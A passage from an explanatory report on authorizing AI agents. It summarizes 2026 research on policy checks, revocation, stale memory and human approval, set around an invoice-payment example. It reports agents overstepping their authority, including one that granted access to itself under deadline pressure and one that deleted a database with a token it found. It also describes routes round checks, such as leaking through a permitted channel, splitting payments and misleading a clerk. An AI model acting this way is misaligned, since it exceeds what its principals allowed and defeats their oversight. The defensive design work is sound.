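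An agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. They deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible. Four recent models exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The lowest rate for any combination of model and software was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol. The overall rate was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high reasoning effort (19.1%).

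In matched tasks, the agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than after malicious injections (17.6%), so resisting attacks is only part of the problem. Some of the violations were trivial, such as reacting to the user's own proposed code change, but Zhang and colleagues counted only violations they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) raises a more basic objection, arguing that even a perfectly aligned model can't verify where its input came from, because the input doesn't contain that information. An agent with excellent judgement can't tell from the March note alone whether Norland sent the email. The right decision would be to ask. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) adds a practical point. A company that changes its payment policy can edit a rule the same afternoon, whereas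 changing a model's trained behaviour means retraining it.

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out that least privilege restricts what an agent can do but doesn't establish that an action suits the task. Both this paper and *Before the Tool Call* conclude that trained behaviour and authorization complement each other.

Some designs combine fixed rules with a model's judgment. In *ActGov* (2026), a separate model only extracts specific facts, such as what kind of source a value came from, and fixed rules make the decision. An attacker might still fool the model about a fact, but can't persuade the model to approve a payment. Google's Beyond Zero, as InfoQ (2026) describes it, applies static policies and adds dynamic controls in riskier situations. Silverlock would first reduce what the agent can do, so that any reasoning system has less to judge.

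For the Norland account, a fixed rule should override judgement, because the office knows exactly which accounts it has approved. Judgement is more useful where nobody can write a list of what is approved, and for noticing when a permitted payment looks odd.

### Leaks through a permitted channel

Some harmful calls satisfy every rule. DelegateGuard, whose rule for narrowing grants limits what a sub-agent can receive, also checks each action. It allows an action only if the requesting agent holds the grant, the purpose falls within it, the grant lists the operation, data labels and destination, and nobody has withdrawn that grant or any grant above it. These conditions all concern the circumstances of a message rather than its text.

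Tran-Truong and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that this leaves a gap that no check of the same kind can close. Let $D$ be the decision, $x$ everything the check takes into account (the holder, purpose, operation, labels, destination and history of the grant), and $m$ the message. If the check ignores the content and the amount of data, then for any two messages $m$ and $m'$

$$D(x, m) = D(x, m')$$

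Suppose an agent has permission to post comments on a public code-review page, and the check allows a harmless comment $m$. If the agent instead tries to post a comment $m'$ that contains a secret, and everything in $x$ stays the same, the check must allow $m'$ too. Anyone who can open the page can then read the secret. The same argument works for any other such destination.

Giving secret data its own label does not solve this problem, because the code reviewer has legitimate reasons to handle that data and its grant already covers the label. In this prototype the agent also declares the labels itself, so a manipulated agent can leave one out.

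The test results match the proof. All remaining leaks in DelegateGuard's longer trials came through the code-review page. In three other workflows with visible destinations, 36 of 84 attacks leaked data, and none did when the researchers treated every destination as internal. A monitor that read the content stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate messages, because those messages were supposed to contain some of the protected information.

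Another remedy is to limit what the agent can write. Silverlock describes a finance agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers each night. Before the software shows the model the report, it closes the agent's channels to the processor and to vendor support. One ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent had permission to open support cases when it started, but no longer does. It can still post a summary to the finance team in a fixed format, with a status and some totals but no free text.

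Silverlock reports no tests of this design and acknowledges that a format that is too loose could still leak data. The same approach would suit the Norland payment. If the payment tool fills in the reference line from the invoice number, the agent can't use that line to pass on another supplier's prices.

### Calls that are harmless one at a time

The clerk may order payments up to €20,000. An agent with a €23,000 invoice could split it into two payments of €11,500, and a check that applies the limit to each call separately would allow both. The office needs a running total for each invoice.

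*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar failure with a calendar agent. Each disclosure was acceptable on its own, but in 22 of 60 runs they together revealed more than the user had agreed to share. With a guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task, the agent still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total of disclosures cut this to zero and blocked none of the harmless runs. The agent used a fairly small Qwen model, and a second model, Gemma 4, never exceeded the limit.

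A running total won't catch everything. Suppose an assistant may tell outsiders when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slots are free but the meeting is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Each offer is allowed on its own, but if the assistant's choice depends on the reason for the meeting, someone who knows the pattern can learn about the interview.

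Pandey and colleagues write the rule as a condition on pairs of runs. If $V(t)$ is the information that the assistant may use in run $t$, and $O(t)$ is what it discloses, then for any two runs with the same purpose

$$V(t) = V(t') \;\Rightarrow\; O(t) = O(t')$$

A single run can't break this rule, because a run always matches itself. So a check that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect a violation. Nine language models judged, step by step, individual runs that together broke the rule, and eight approved every step. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, objected in 3 of 30 cases, but it also objected to a harmless run. When given both runs together, eight of the nine models detected the violation every time.

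A company could test for this by running its agent on pairs of cases that differ only in the private detail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such leak in 80 trials. That is reassuring, but the result came from one model's behaviour, not from the check on each call.

### Wrong rules and routes around the check

A check enforces its policy, including any mistakes in it. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside address to DelegateGuard's grants, as a developer might for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded even though the software was working correctly. Several mistakes that made the policy too strict, such as omitting the right to send anything, blocked all 45 legitimate actions. Somebody would quickly notice the blocked actions, but the extra address could stay in place for years.

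*Agenra* (2026) describes a check whose core has computer-checked proofs, but even this check can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote. If an employee had accepted the March email and updated the supplier records, ScopeGate would approve the payment because the account would be on its list.

Agenra's guarantees also hold only if every relevant action goes through the check. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found in an unrelated file. If the invoice agent can run commands and finds a copy of the bank key, it can contact the bank without using the payment tool. The office can make this harder by keeping the key where the agent can't read it and blocking network connections that don't pass through the gateway. The office also has to look for programs that act on what the agent writes, such as one that pays everything in a queue each night.

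ScopeGate checks only tool calls, so the agent can also get around it through its ordinary replies. After a refusal, the agent might tell the clerk that Norland has changed banks and that the supplier records are out of date. If the clerk believes this and updates the records, the next attempt will pass all five stages.

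## Ending permissions: expiry and revocation

Suppose the clerk authorises the Norland payment on Monday, and the agent receives a token for invoice 2231, limited to €18,400 and to the account in the supplier records. The token expires on Friday at 5 pm. If the clerk changes their mind or moves to another job by Wednesday, the payment service would still accept the token.

### Four ways for a permission to end

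A permission should end when its token expires, the task is finished, or the person who gave it withdraws consent or loses the right to give it. Any of these could apply to the Norland payment.

| Ending | Example | How the payment service could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The token expires | It is 5 pm on Friday | It compares the token with the clock |
| The task finishes | The agent pays the invoice on Tuesday | Trusted software records that the agent has used the grant |
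| The clerk withdraws consent | The goods are faulty, and on Wednesday the clerk cancels the payment | Someone passes on the clerk's decision |
| The clerk loses the right to grant | On Thursday the clerk moves to the sales office | Someone passes on the change of role and works out which grants relied on it |

A token's lifetime tracks only expiry. The authorization server writes the expiry time into the token on Monday, and nothing that happens in the warehouse on Wednesday changes it. The agent's right to pay should end at the earliest of the four times,

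$$t_{\text{end}} = \min(t_{\text{expiry}},\ t_{\text{task}},\ t_{\text{consent}},\ t_{\text{grantor}})$$

but the token works until $t_{\text{expiry}}$. If the clerk cancels the payment at 5 pm on Wednesday, the agent can still make it for another two days.

A shorter lifetime narrows this gap but may cut off an agent mid-task. Programs therefore often hold a refresh token, a second credential that they exchange for new access tokens as the old ones expire. Unless someone cancels the refresh token, the agent can keep renewing its access after the clerk no longer wants the payment made.

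Agents also work fast. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) points out that a token's lifetime limits how long an outdated permission lasts, but not how many actions an agent takes in that time. An agent that makes $v$ calls a second can make $v \times L$ calls during a lifetime of $L$ seconds. At two payments a second, it can make 600 payments with a five-minute token. The paper proposes instead limiting the number of operations an agent can perform before it has to check its permission again. The limit for the Norland invoice should be one operation.

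### Cancelling a token early

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard way to cancel OAuth tokens. A program sends the authorization server a token it no longer needs. The server checks that the token belongs to that program and then invalidates it.

Whether the payment service can detect a cancelled token depends on the kind of token. Some access tokens are only reference numbers, so the service has to check with the authorization server what each one allows. Once the server has cancelled the token, the next request fails. Other tokens are self-contained, like the signed token in the earlier example of token exchange. The service can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server, so a cancelled token still passes these checks until it expires. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest either notifying the service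 of the cancellation, though they define no standard method for this, or using short lifetimes to limit the delay.

The standard requires servers to support cancelling refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. If a company cancels the agent's refresh token, the agent can no longer use it to renew its access, but the current access token may keep working until it expires.

This procedure also relies on the program holding the token to request its cancellation. That works when a user logs out of an app, but helps little against an agent that has stopped following instructions. The standard allows the person who gave the grant to withdraw it separately, and leaves each server to decide which related tokens to cancel. In a draft for the IETF that expired in October 2026, Chen and Su object that cancelling an agent's token leaves its sub-agents' tokens valid. This is a danger with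 token exchange, which does not tightly link the new token to the old one.

### PORTICO: permissions that end with the task

Approvals that users save in some coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, can outlast the task they were given for. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that instead ties a coding agent's temporary permissions to parts of its task. PORTICO sits between the model and the tools and follows a contract written in advance. The contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may ask for later, what is off limits, and which events end each temporary permission.

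In the main example, the agent has to add an optional timeout setting to one file, `src/api.py`, and carry it through to another, `src/serialization.py`.

1. The agent starts with access to the API file, its test and the command that runs the test.
2. It tries to read some notes on packaging. PORTICO refuses, because the contract forbids it.
3. It asks for the serialization file. The contract allows this on request, so PORTICO issues a "handle", a temporary reference that works only for this file and this purpose.
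4. The agent uses the handle to read and edit the file.
5. The tests pass. PORTICO closes the permission and removes the handle from the options it shows the model.
6. If the agent tries the old handle again, PORTICO refuses before anything happens to the file.

The file's name and contents may still be in the model's memory, since PORTICO removes only access. To use the file again, the agent needs a new grant, which depends on a fresh event such as a new phase of the work or a person's approval.

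Only events from trusted sources can close or extend a permission. PORTICO accepts the result of a test it ran itself, a change of phase in the software that manages the work, or a decision by an authenticated person. If the model writes that it has finished a subtask, PORTICO logs the statement but does not change the permission. Similarly, the invoice agent's permission would close when the payment service confirms that it has paid invoice 2231, whatever the agent reports.

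Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that started with the same permissions and issued the same grants at the same moments, but never ended them. Both completed all 10 test runs without going outside the task. The agent then tried to reread a file after its permission to do so should have ended. PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts, and the other system allowed all 10. The result was the same in six further cases with a live model, where the old permissions were for writing files, changing version-control data or contacting outside servers.

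The comparison system differed from PORTICO only in that it never ended permissions, so these perfect scores mainly confirm that PORTICO works as designed. They also show that a system can always keep an agent within its task and still leave it with access it no longer needs, but they don't measure how often agents misuse old permissions in ordinary work.

The more informative result is that PORTICO's agent finished fewer tasks. On one set of coding tasks, it completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed list of permitted tools. In 42 combinations of task and model on real software projects, it completed 31, while the version that never closed a permission completed all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the difference to contracts that ended a permission too early or offered no way to reopen it, and to models that didn't ask for a new grant. Somebody also has to write the contracts,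 and the study didn't measure how long that takes. An accounts office would find this easier than a software team, because it can say exactly when an invoice is paid.

### Withdrawing consent after the work has started

*Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that when a user withdraws an agent's authority, the agent's credentials should become invalid and any pending automated work should stop, but the user's own account should stay intact. Stopping pending work is harder than meeting the other two requirements.

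Suppose the agent submits the Norland payment on Tuesday, and the payment service queues it for Friday. On Wednesday the clerk withdraws consent and the office cancels the token. The service checked the token on Tuesday and might not check it again. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted. Only the service that will carry out the request can stop it.

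*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines several signals that might lead the office to believe wrongly that it has stopped the payment.

| Signal | What it establishes | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's software acknowledges the cancellation | It accepted the request to cancel, or tried to act on it | Work it has already passed on may continue |
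| The agent's process has ended | That one process has stopped | Queued payments, scheduled jobs and other credentials may still work |
| The server has revoked the token | Services that check with the server will refuse this token | Other tokens derived from it may work, and a service may complete payments it has accepted |

A more reliable method is to check the permission again just before the money moves. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose authority has a version number. The agent gets approval for an order under version 41 and puts it in a queue. New evidence then leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the software compares the two numbers and rejects it, even though the agent's credentials haven't changed and nobody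 has edited the policy. Norland's payment could carry a version number too, and the clerk's change of mind would make that number out of date.

The tests of this idea are small. Zhu and Wang ran a scheduled action under several conditions. The action went ahead in two runs where they only cancelled the task, and in one where they withdrew the authority centrally but put no block at the receiving service. When the block was in place, the service rejected the action. No outside provider took part in these tests, and Shajari used only a simulated trading system. The logic seems sound, but it helps the accounts office only if its bank or payment service will make the late check.

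If a service doesn't reply in time, it can be unclear whether a payment went through. Withdrawing the grant will prevent a second attempt, but it won't show whether the first one succeeded. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping the request on record as unresolved until the service can confirm what happened. Zhu and Wang's system reports "indeterminate" in such cases, so that nobody mistakes a missing reply for a successful shutdown.

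Withdrawing consent can stop an agent from sending more data, but it can't retrieve what other parties have already received. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that one task may involve failed steps and fallback attempts that each expose different data to different parties.

### Withdrawn rules that stay in memory

The agent's memory can also keep a rule after the company has withdrawn it. Suppose the manufacturer lowers the clerk's payment limit from €20,000 to €10,000. Many memory systems keep the old statement and mark it as no longer valid, so that someone can later see what the rule was. If the agent searches its memory for the clerk's limit, it may find both figures, and only the old one permits the Norland payment.

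In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. They loaded each with a withdrawn policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and gave the results to an agent that had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new one did not. They used nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials for each pairing.

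When Shen and colleagues stored the old policy with an explicit mark of its status, two configurations still returned it: Graphiti with its default settings, and mem0 after the researchers switched off the filter that normally hides expired records. Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%) across the two configurations, and in 44.2% of trials with Graphiti alone. The combined rate is a fair measure of what agents do when they see a withdrawn policy, but not of how mem0 behaves by default. With mem0's filter on, agents took no unsafe actions in 810 trials.

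Filtering out withdrawn records at retrieval reduced unsafe actions to zero in both configurations. An instruction in the prompt to disregard superseded facts only lowered the rate from 43.1% to 37.2%. Retrieval gave the agent the text of both policies without their dates or status, so it had no reliable way to tell which one had been superseded. Both systems also ranked the old policy above the new one in every scenario. Shen and colleagues suggest this is because old policies tend to use more absolute wording, which the search favours.

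Every model tested took unsafe actions, at rates ranging from 15.0% for a fast version of Grok 4 to 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5.5 at 33.3%. The rate was 81.0% in the four scenarios whose prompt didn't address the action and 12.9% in the five whose prompt forbade it. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the prompt alone.

A filter can remove a withdrawn rule only if the system has marked it as withdrawn. In another set of tests, the researchers gave each system ordinary text announcing the change of policy, and the system had to infer that the old rule no longer applied. Mem0, langmem and cognee recorded the withdrawal in none of the nine scenarios, Graphiti in four and Zep in six. But Zep doesn't pass this status to the application, so developers can't filter by it.

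An agent's own notes can also keep a withdrawn policy in effect after the filter removes it. In an experiment with Graphiti, Shen and colleagues took cases where an agent had acted on the withdrawn policy and saved its decision as a new record. The filter removed the old policy, but the new record was marked as current, and the next agent took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs. When the decision went through Graphiti's usual process for adding memories, the system discarded most of these notes and the rate was 7.5%. The invoice agent could create the same problem by saving "Norland's €18,400 is within the clerk's limit" before the limit changed, because deleting the old limit would not delete that note.

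A second agent is a poor safeguard if it uses the same memory. In 341 of the 354 runs where the first agent chose the unsafe action, a second agent that searched the same memory with its own question chose it too. The accounts office should therefore keep the clerk's current limit in the policy check, and the software should read it from there for every payment, whatever the agent's memory contains.

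### When a grantor loses the right to grant

If the clerk moves to the sales office, the agent should lose the authority it received from the clerk. But if the head of accounts has separately authorised the agent to pay the same invoice, that permission should remain. A list of what the agent may do today would not show who granted each permission.

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, illustrate this with an agent that has scheduled a data export. Imagine the agent in two organisations:

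- In organisation A, the organisation gave a manager permission to export the data, and the manager passed it to the agent.
- In organisation B, the same grants exist, but the organisation also gave the agent permission directly.

Both agents have identical access to the data, and both may export it today. Both organisations then withdraw their manager's permission. The agent in A relied solely on that permission, so the system must now block its export. The agent in B still has its independent grant, so it may still export the data.

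Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a general rule for deciding who loses authority. They draw each grant as an arrow from giver to recipient, starting from the people or organisations that hold authority in their own right. If $G$ is the whole set of arrows and someone withdraws grant $e$, the agents that should lose authority are

$$\mathrm{reach}(G) \setminus \mathrm{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

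which means those that a path of arrows reached before the withdrawal and no path reaches after it.

Simpler methods can cancel too much or too little. Cancelling everything below the withdrawn grant would stop the agent in organisation B, even though it still has a valid permission. Cancelling only what one company can see may miss a sub-agent that another company runs. In 500 recorded runs of LangGraph workflows, Liu and colleagues found 320 cases where the first method would have cut off a shared agent that still had another source of authority.

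Withdrawals can also interact. Suppose the clerk and the head of accounts have both authorised the agent, and both withdraw at the same moment. A program that checks each withdrawal separately will cancel nothing, because each time the agent still has the other grant. The program has to remove both grants before it checks for remaining paths of authority.

Under the rule, any one grant is enough. That would be wrong for a payment that needs approval from both people, because losing either approval should stop it. Liu and colleagues also don't address how to notify every service of a withdrawal, so VERA can identify which agents should stop but can't guarantee that they stop in time.

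### Why a list of current permissions is too little

Choi and colleagues work out how much information a system must store to make these decisions correctly every time. In one example, there is a single permission that $N$ agents might hold, and any agent with the permission may pass it on.

1. If nobody ever revokes a grant, an agent that gains the permission keeps it for good. The system needs one yes-or-no entry per agent, or $N$ entries, and can forget who gave the permission to whom.
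2. Once revocation is possible, the system also needs to know which grants support each agent. An agent could have received the permission from the organisation or from any of the other $N-1$ agents, which makes $N$ possible givers.
3. With $N$ possible givers for each of $N$ agents, there are $N \times N = N^2$ possible grants, and the full record needs a yes-or-no entry for each.

The proof shows that no record can be much shorter and still do the same job. Suppose the organisation gives the permission to agent 1, agent 1 gives it to agent 2, and so on to agent $N$. Some agents may also receive it through shortcuts, such as a grant from agent 1 directly to agent 4. Shortcuts don't change who has the permission or who can pass it to whom, so a list of current access is the same with or without them. But if someone later revokes every other grant to agent 4, agent 4 keeps its access only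 if that shortcut exists. Any of the $N(N-1)/2$ possible shortcuts could matter in this way, so the system needs at least that many yes-or-no entries, a number that grows with the square of $N$.

A system with 40 agents needs 40 entries if nobody can revoke permissions, and between 780 and 1,600 if revocation is possible. Storage is hardly an obstacle, since 1,600 entries fit in 200 bytes. But a model might well save only a short summary of who currently has access, which leaves out information that a later revocation will require.

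A company can keep a smaller record by allowing each agent only one giver at a time. The record then grows in proportion to $N \log N$, which is much less than $N^2$ but still more than $N$. However, no agent can have an independent grant to fall back on, so the export in organisation B would stop too.

### Can a model keep track of revocations?

Choi and colleagues also tested language models on pairs of cases like the two organisations. The cases in each pair had the same current permissions, later revocation and question, but opposite correct answers. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both cases correctly.

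Researchers gave four open models an extract of at most 256 tokens from the history of grants. Three got none of the 16 pairs right and the fourth got two. When the researchers added the authorization system's trusted decision on whether to allow the request, three models got all 16 right and the fourth got 15. That decision was itself the answer, so this test shows that the models would follow a reliable source, but not that they could work out permissions themselves.

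GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right without such help when it had the whole history, but none when it had only the extract. The two extracts in each pair were identical, so no model could have used them to tell the cases apart.

Keeping a good record over time was harder for the models than using one. Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 had to update a limited memory as events arrived, without knowing what the final question would be. They answered 57 and 61 of 96 pairs correctly. Given an exact record, which always fitted within the same limit, they answered 94 and 88 correctly. Some of their own records left out a grant that another grant depended on. Even a sound record didn't guarantee a correct answer. In the cases about expiry, 30 of Gemma's 32 pairs of memories passed the researchers' checks, but Gemma answered only 15 of those 30 correctly.

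In separate runs, the researchers tested letting software outside the model make the final decision. When the authorisation result was only advice, Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in 128 cases, and the system carried out all eight. When the software enforced the result, Qwen attempted eight more in another 128 cases, and none went through. The model's judgement was equally poor in both sets of runs, with no pair fully correct. The software could block these actions because it had a trusted ledger of every grant and revocation. The accounts office would need such a ledger too, and someone would have to record the clerk's move to the sales office on the day it happened.

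## Human approval and the record of who authorised what

A trusted ledger of grants helps only if the people who approved them knew what they were approving and had the right to approve it. Suppose the policy check has blocked the Norland payment, and the agent asks the clerk, "Pay Norland Packaging €18,400?" The clerk knows the invoice is due and clicks "yes", but this confirms only that the company owes Norland money, which nobody doubted. The question left out the account number and the March email, and this clerk has no right to change supplier details anyway.

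### What an approval has to fix

Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, follows one request from start to finish in *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* (Biometric Update, November 2026). A hypothetical employee, Emily, has a customer review the next day and asks her company's assistant for permission to view a dashboard about the customer, Acme. Her sign-in establishes who she is and her request states what she wants, but neither determines what the assistant may do for her.

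The workflow first takes Emily's identity from her signed-in session and matches it to her account in the analytics application. The agent looks for the dashboard in a catalogue that lists only what she is allowed to know about and, if two match, asks her to choose. A policy check confirms that she works on Acme and is allowed to request viewing access. Then the agent shows her exactly what it will submit, and she confirms.

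| What the approval fixes | Emily's request | The Norland payment |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Emily, from her signed-in session | The clerk, within the clerk's payment limit |
| Which agent may act | The company's assistant | The invoice agent |
| The object | One dashboard, by its system identifier | Invoice 2231 |
| The action and its values | Submit one request for viewing access | Pay €18,400 to one account, with the number in full |
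| When it lapses | After one use, or after a set time if unused | After one payment, or on Friday at 5 pm |

Emily's confirmation only lets the agent request access to the dashboard. Someone with authority over the dashboard must still grant it. Sending the Norland payment to the new account also requires two decisions, one on the payment and one on the change of account.

### The agent that tried to grant access itself

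Vuppala's design grew out of a test in which the tester mentioned to an agent that the dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent called the part of the application that changes permissions instead of filing the request it was supposed to file. Nobody had attacked it or told it to do this. This is one developer's anecdote, with no count of how often it happened, but agents in tests by Zhang and colleagues overstepped in much the same way under ordinary pressure.

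In the repaired design, the agent's connection can check who has access but can't change it. A separate provisioning service can change access, using a credential the agent never sees. When the designated approver agrees, the provisioning service reads the account, dashboard and access level from the workflow's record and ignores anything the agent writes. It also checks that Emily is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. If Emily has since left the Acme account, the workflow pauses.

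The accounts office could copy this by having the payment service take the account number from the approval record and ignore the one in the agent's call.

### One use, safe retries and proof of a person

Biometric Update describes a request system that compares each submission with the approval and accepts a match only once, returning a tracking number. If the system saves the request but its reply never arrives, the agent can't tell whether the request succeeded and will probably try again. The system therefore answers an identical retry from the same caller with the original tracking number, without creating a new request. A request for a different dashboard, or for more than viewing access, needs a new confirmation.

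Retries matter more when money is involved. If the bank pays Norland and the reply gets lost, a careless retry pays the €18,400 twice. Under a strict one-use rule that doesn't record the result, the agent could report a failure for an invoice that the bank has paid.

The approval also has to come from a person, but an agent that operates the clerk's browser may be able to click "approve" itself. According to Biometric Update, a signed-in session is enough for routine requests, but riskier ones should require something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check that tests for a live person. A passkey is a private key on someone's phone or computer, and it signs only after they unlock the device.

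A tap on an approval button proves only that somebody was there, not what they thought they were approving. The record should therefore include what the approval screen showed them. It would also be wise to have ordinary software, rather than the agent, compose that screen from the values in the call, because a manipulated agent could describe a payment to a stranger as a payment to Norland.

### Payment mandates

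Inside one company, the request system can look up an approval, but a shop that receives an order from a stranger's agent can't, so the approval has to be sent with the order. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with mandates, which are signed statements of what a buyer has authorised. The "intent" and "cart" mandates that South described belong to an earlier version. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, and released version 0.2, which supports payments with no person present. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates the release to 28 April.

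AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. The checkout mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy these items, and the payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. If the buyer is present, a purchase goes like this:

1. The shop signs a description of the finished order, $J$, and sends it to the shopping agent.
2. The agent prepares both mandates and ties them to the order with a fingerprint, $H(J)$.
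3. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, shows the buyer the order and obtains a signature.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that holds the buyer's payment details. That company checks it and releases a credential for this purchase.
5. The shop recomputes the fingerprint, checks the checkout mandate and takes the payment. The agent gets signed receipts.

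If the agent swaps one item after the buyer has signed, the fingerprint no longer matches and the shop refuses the order.

A buyer who won't be present signs "open" mandates instead. These contain a set of constraints $C$ (say, two concert tickets for at most €150), the agent's public key and an expiry time $t_{\text{exp}}$, which AP2 recommends making as early as the task allows. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for a particular order with its own key. Besides checking both signatures, the shop and the payment companies each check the constraints that concern them. In simplified form, the purchase goes ahead only if

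$$J \in C \quad \text{and} \quad t < t_{\text{exp}}$$

so people who have never met the buyer can verify that the order falls within what the buyer approved. If there is a dispute, the mandates and receipts together give evidence of what each side saw.

AP2 rightly treats the agent as a potential attacker, but it still relies on the agent in places. The agent drafts the constraints that the buyer signs, so a buyer who doesn't read them may approve the wrong ones. The agent is also responsible for not using the same approval twice, and must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection. A careful payment company would keep its own record of used approvals. Verifiers can also accept some signatures because the agent's provider is on a trusted list, in which case they rely on the provider to have asked the buyer.

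A signature also can't record how much of a monthly budget the agent has already spent. EMVCo, the technical body behind the card industry's EMV specifications, published a draft framework, with comments open until 30 September 2026. EMVCo suggests in the draft that recurring purchases and cumulative budgets may need a shared record of the buyer's intent, which the companies involved could consult and update.

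AP2 is designed for shopping and doesn't suit supplier invoices well, but the accounts office could use a signature like the shop's in the first step. If Norland signed its invoices with a key that the office had verified before March, the office could tell whether the new account number came from Norland.

### Do people read what they approve?

Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, recalls building a system for a consumer technology company that recorded exactly which version of the terms of service each user had accepted. The median time on the acceptance screen was under four seconds, so the records proved that users had accepted the terms but not that they had understood them. This recollection concerns long legal documents, and people may take more care over a payment. Still, four seconds is enough to read "Pay Norland €18,400?" but hardly enough to compare a long account number with the one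 in the supplier records.

Anthropic's experience with Claude Code is closer to the invoice agent case. When the company introduced auto mode in March, it reported that users approved 93% of the agent's permission prompts. A careful user would also approve most prompts, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users weren't reading them. A better test would mix some bad requests in with the good ones and measure how many of the bad ones users catch.

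Auto mode's reviewing model missed about one in six of the actions that went too far. It does much better than a user who clicks "yes" to everything, but may well do worse than one who reads each request. When a model approves a command, the log should record the approval as the model's decision, not the user's.

### Frequent prompts or standing consent

Suppose the office pays 40 invoices a week and the agent needs a clerk's approval for each one. The clerk will see about 2,000 prompts a year, and perhaps one of them will involve a fraudulent account. By the time it appears, the clerk may have approved a thousand payments without having a reason to reject one. Asking can still help because a person may notice a problem that no rule anticipated, such as an invoice for goods that never arrived.

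Standing consent spares the clerk from approving every payment, but its wording matters. "Pay whatever is due" would cover the account in the March email and could remain in force long after anyone remembers giving it. "Pay approved invoices, up to €20,000 each, to accounts in the supplier records, until the end of June" removes nearly all the approval prompts while excluding that account.

For this office, the narrow standing consent seems clearly better, with a prompt for anything outside it. A new supplier, a changed account or an unusually large bill might come up a few times a month, so each prompt could require a passkey tap and show where the account number came from. This works because software can enforce the standing rule.

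### What an audit record needs

If the payment has gone to the wrong account, the finance director has to find out how. According to Biometric Update, a change made through a borrowed administrator account looks legitimate because the account is an administrator's, but nothing records who wanted the change or who, if anyone, approved it. The record "Accounts software paid Norland" has the same defect, since it would be the same whether the clerk had ordered the payment or a stranger's email had prompted it.

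Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three. To do this for the June payment, the director would need:

- the clerk's request, with its time and exact wording
- the agent's identity and the person it was acting for, which a suitable token can supply
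- the approval, including who gave it, how they confirmed it, what the screen showed and when it would lapse
- the version of the policy in force, and its decision
- the call that the software executed, with every value, and the bank's reply
- the source of the account number
- any retries, cancellations and refused attempts

Refusals are easy to leave out of the record, but they can help explain later events. If the agent was refused three times on Monday when it tried to use the new account, and somebody added that account to the supplier records on Tuesday, the director would want to know about the refusals. Kadaboina points out that an unrecorded refusal looks the same as a silent failure.

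Kadaboina proposes that agents using other companies' services also record, for each action, which clause of the service's policy they considered, what they decided and why. Each record refers to the terms the agent accepted. Digital signatures can reveal later changes to the records, but they don't prove when somebody signed or stop the two sides from agreeing to rewrite the whole history. Where these limits matter, the two sides can store a fingerprint of each record in an outside log that nobody can edit.

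The agent's stated reasons are the least reliable part of such a record because a model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with why it acted. OpenClaw's agent told Summer Yue that it remembered her instruction, but that statement didn't establish why it had acted as it did. The director should rely mainly on entries that software outside the model writes to a log the agent can't edit.

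A complete log can help the company recover the €18,400, correct the rule that failed and decide who is responsible, but only refusing the transfer would have prevented the loss.

### Whose approval is needed

The approvals described so far have mostly come from the agent's own side, but the service at the other end may object even if the user has agreed to everything. Amazon did so when Perplexity, an AI company, released its Comet browser in 2025. Comet includes the Assistant, an agent that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon told Perplexity both before and after the launch that its agents weren't welcome. The dispute centred on Perplexity's decision not to have Comet identify the Assistant to websites, because identification would have let Amazon block it.

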